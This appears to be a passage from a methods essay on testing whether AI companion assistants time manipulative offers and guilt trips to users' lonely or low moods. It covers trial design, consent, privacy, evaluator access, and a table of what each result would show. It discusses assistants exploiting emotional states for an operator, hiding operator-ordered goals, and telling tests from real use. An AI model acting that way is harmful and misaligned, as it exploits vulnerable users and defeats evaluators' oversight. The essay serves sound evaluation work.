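**The assistant may have caused the mood.** Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. That link could arise because companions make people lonelier or because unhappy people turn to them. In the withholding experiment, the evaluator can measure each user's mood the next day to see whether the attempts lower it. A trial of a few weeks can't undo the effects of a relationship that began a year earlier, so some of the assistant's influence on mood will go undetected.

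**One attempt can affect the response to the next.** A user who received a guilt trip on Monday may react differently to an offer on Tuesday. Randomization spreads this influence evenly between the groups, but the results describe people who have already faced many attempts. The evaluator can analyze each user's first attempt separately and leave a gap between schedules, although a one-week gap may be too short if effects last that long. The method of Lin and Qian also allows the effect to change during the trial, so the evaluator can check whether users tire of the offers.

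**A mood survey can change the mood it measures.** People who have just named a feeling may be less influenced by it. The evaluator can survey users on a random quarter of evenings, rely on the classifier for the rest, and compare how well attempts work with and without the survey. If the difference is large, the evaluator should count only the evenings without a survey.

**Coders can mistake comfort for influence.** A question such as "Do you want to tell me about it?" could be either. Jiang and colleagues did not count sympathy, explanations of costs, or appeals to the customer's situation that argued against the operator's option as exploitative. An evaluator could code open questions separately and report the timing contingency with and without them. If the contingency appears only when these questions count as influence attempts, the evidence of exploitation is weak.

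**Testing many states produces false alarms.** If an evaluator tests ten states separately and the assistant responds to none of them, the chance of at least one significant result is about 40 percent. A stricter threshold of 0.5 percent for each state solves this but raises the required sample from 680 to about 1,160 conversations per state. It is better to name one main state in advance, treat the others as exploratory, and repeat any surprising result with new conversations.

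The evaluator also shouldn't merge user states to save money, because their effects can differ. The models in Jiang's study targeted users who were anxious or worried about money, but they exploited users who lacked knowledge 3.4 points less often than knowledgeable users, and having nobody to ask made no difference.

### How to protect the people in the trial

An evaluator shouldn't make users of a companion app sad, as psychologists do to volunteers with film clips, because some of those users may be depressed or suicidal. Simulated users can play the distressed person when the evaluator needs to control the mood. With real users, the evaluator should wait for moods to occur naturally and only block attempts to influence them that the assistant was going to make anyway, so that nobody faces more pressure than they would have without the trial.

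The evaluator can withhold more than half of the attempts. Qian and colleagues note that researchers can reduce the burden on participants by making the less burdensome option more likely. Withholding 70 percent would require about a fifth more drafted attempts than withholding half. If early results show that attempts made when users are in low moods are causing harm, the evaluator should stop the trial and the operator should end those attempts for all users.

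Consent is harder, because people who know exactly what the evaluator is testing may behave differently. In Wei's experiment, the chatbot's advantage in rated persuasiveness fell from 1.42 points to 0.33 after people learned about the sensing. The drop could also have occurred because the disclosure always came halfway through, when people were more tired or more used to arguing with a chatbot. The researchers limited the deception to two conversations about everyday opinions, let people stop at any time and explained everything afterwards. Users of a companion app could agree in advance to random variation in some replies, knowing that they will get a full explanation at the end and can then withdraw their data.

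The data will include messages people write when they feel worst. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, left out temporary chats, removed identifying information automatically and reported only totals. A trial about emotions should also ask for specific permission, since few people who leave a data-sharing setting on will have a study of their loneliness in mind. The software that labels moods could run on the operator's servers or the user's device and send the evaluator only counts.

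The results are also sensitive. An operator could exploit users with a table showing which moods make them most likely to buy. The evaluator should keep those estimates from the operator's sales and training teams and publish them only in a form too coarse to guide targeting.

### What access evaluators need

Anyone with an ordinary account can run the experiment with simulated users, if the app's terms permit it. Conversations people have made public can make the test more realistic. When Williams and colleagues replayed a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their estimates of how often OpenAI's newer models misbehaved were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. Old public chats are therefore a usable but imperfect substitute for recent private ones, and they may contain few of the intimate conversations people have with companion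 apps.

Outsiders might be able to withhold attempts without the operator's help. *AI Watchdog* is a browser tool that monitors a conversation and warns the user about manipulative replies, using a classifier separate from the chatbot. A similar tool could hide a random half of the attempts from people who had agreed to take part. But the original reply would stay in the assistant's conversation history, so the assistant might later refer to an offer the user never saw. The tool also wouldn't work inside a phone app.

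The remaining tests require the operator's cooperation. Evaluators need control over the notification schedule to shuffle it, a frozen copy of the assistant to test for learning, and sales records to measure the results. They also need assurance that they are testing the version customers get, including its hidden instructions and memory.

To find out why an assistant behaves as it does, testers need to see the operator's instructions and what the training rewarded. Jiang and colleagues trained software to tell from a conversation alone whether the operator had ordered the assistant to push an option. When the operator had also told the assistant to hide its goal, the software did little better than guessing, with a score of 0.53. Training it on several styles of instruction raised the score to 0.84. That is good enough to help choose whom to investigate, but too unreliable to prove what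 an operator intended.

### What each result would mean

Even a large test that finds no exploitative timing covers only the emotional states, requests and assistant versions that the evaluator tried. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns about its own alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings." If an assistant makes attempts in 10 percent of both calm and lonely conversations, with 680 of each, the true gap could still be about 3 percentage points in either direction.

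| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| More attempts in the low state; users are more susceptible then; they object later or cancel more often | The assistant exploits that state. This is the strongest case. |
| More attempts in the low state; users are more susceptible then; they endorse the attempts later | The assistant times its influence, but the evidence doesn't show exploitation. |
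| More attempts in the low state; susceptibility is about the same in both | The assistant responds to mood but doesn't detectably profit from it. Imitation of human text is a plausible cause. |
| More attempts in the low state; no data from real users | There is a timing contingency, which justifies asking for a trial with users. |
| Equal attempts in both states; users are more susceptible in the low one | The assistant doesn't time its attempts, but the operator would gain if it did. Repeat the test after each update, and consider limiting attempts overall. |
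| Fewer attempts in the low state | The assistant spares people in that mood, or attempts don't pay off then. Test other states, such as boredom and relief. |
| The app's schedule beats the full shuffle but not the one that keeps each message's hour | The operator gains from the time of day. Users' moods may be part of the reason, but the app need not detect them. |
| The gap grows in the live version but not in the frozen copy | Training, new instructions or another change made the assistant more responsive to mood. The list of changes may show which. |
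| No gap, and the model could tell the test from real use | No conclusion about how it treats customers. |
| No gap in a large test that the model could not tell from real use | Any contingency in the states and requests tested is probably smaller than the margin of error. |
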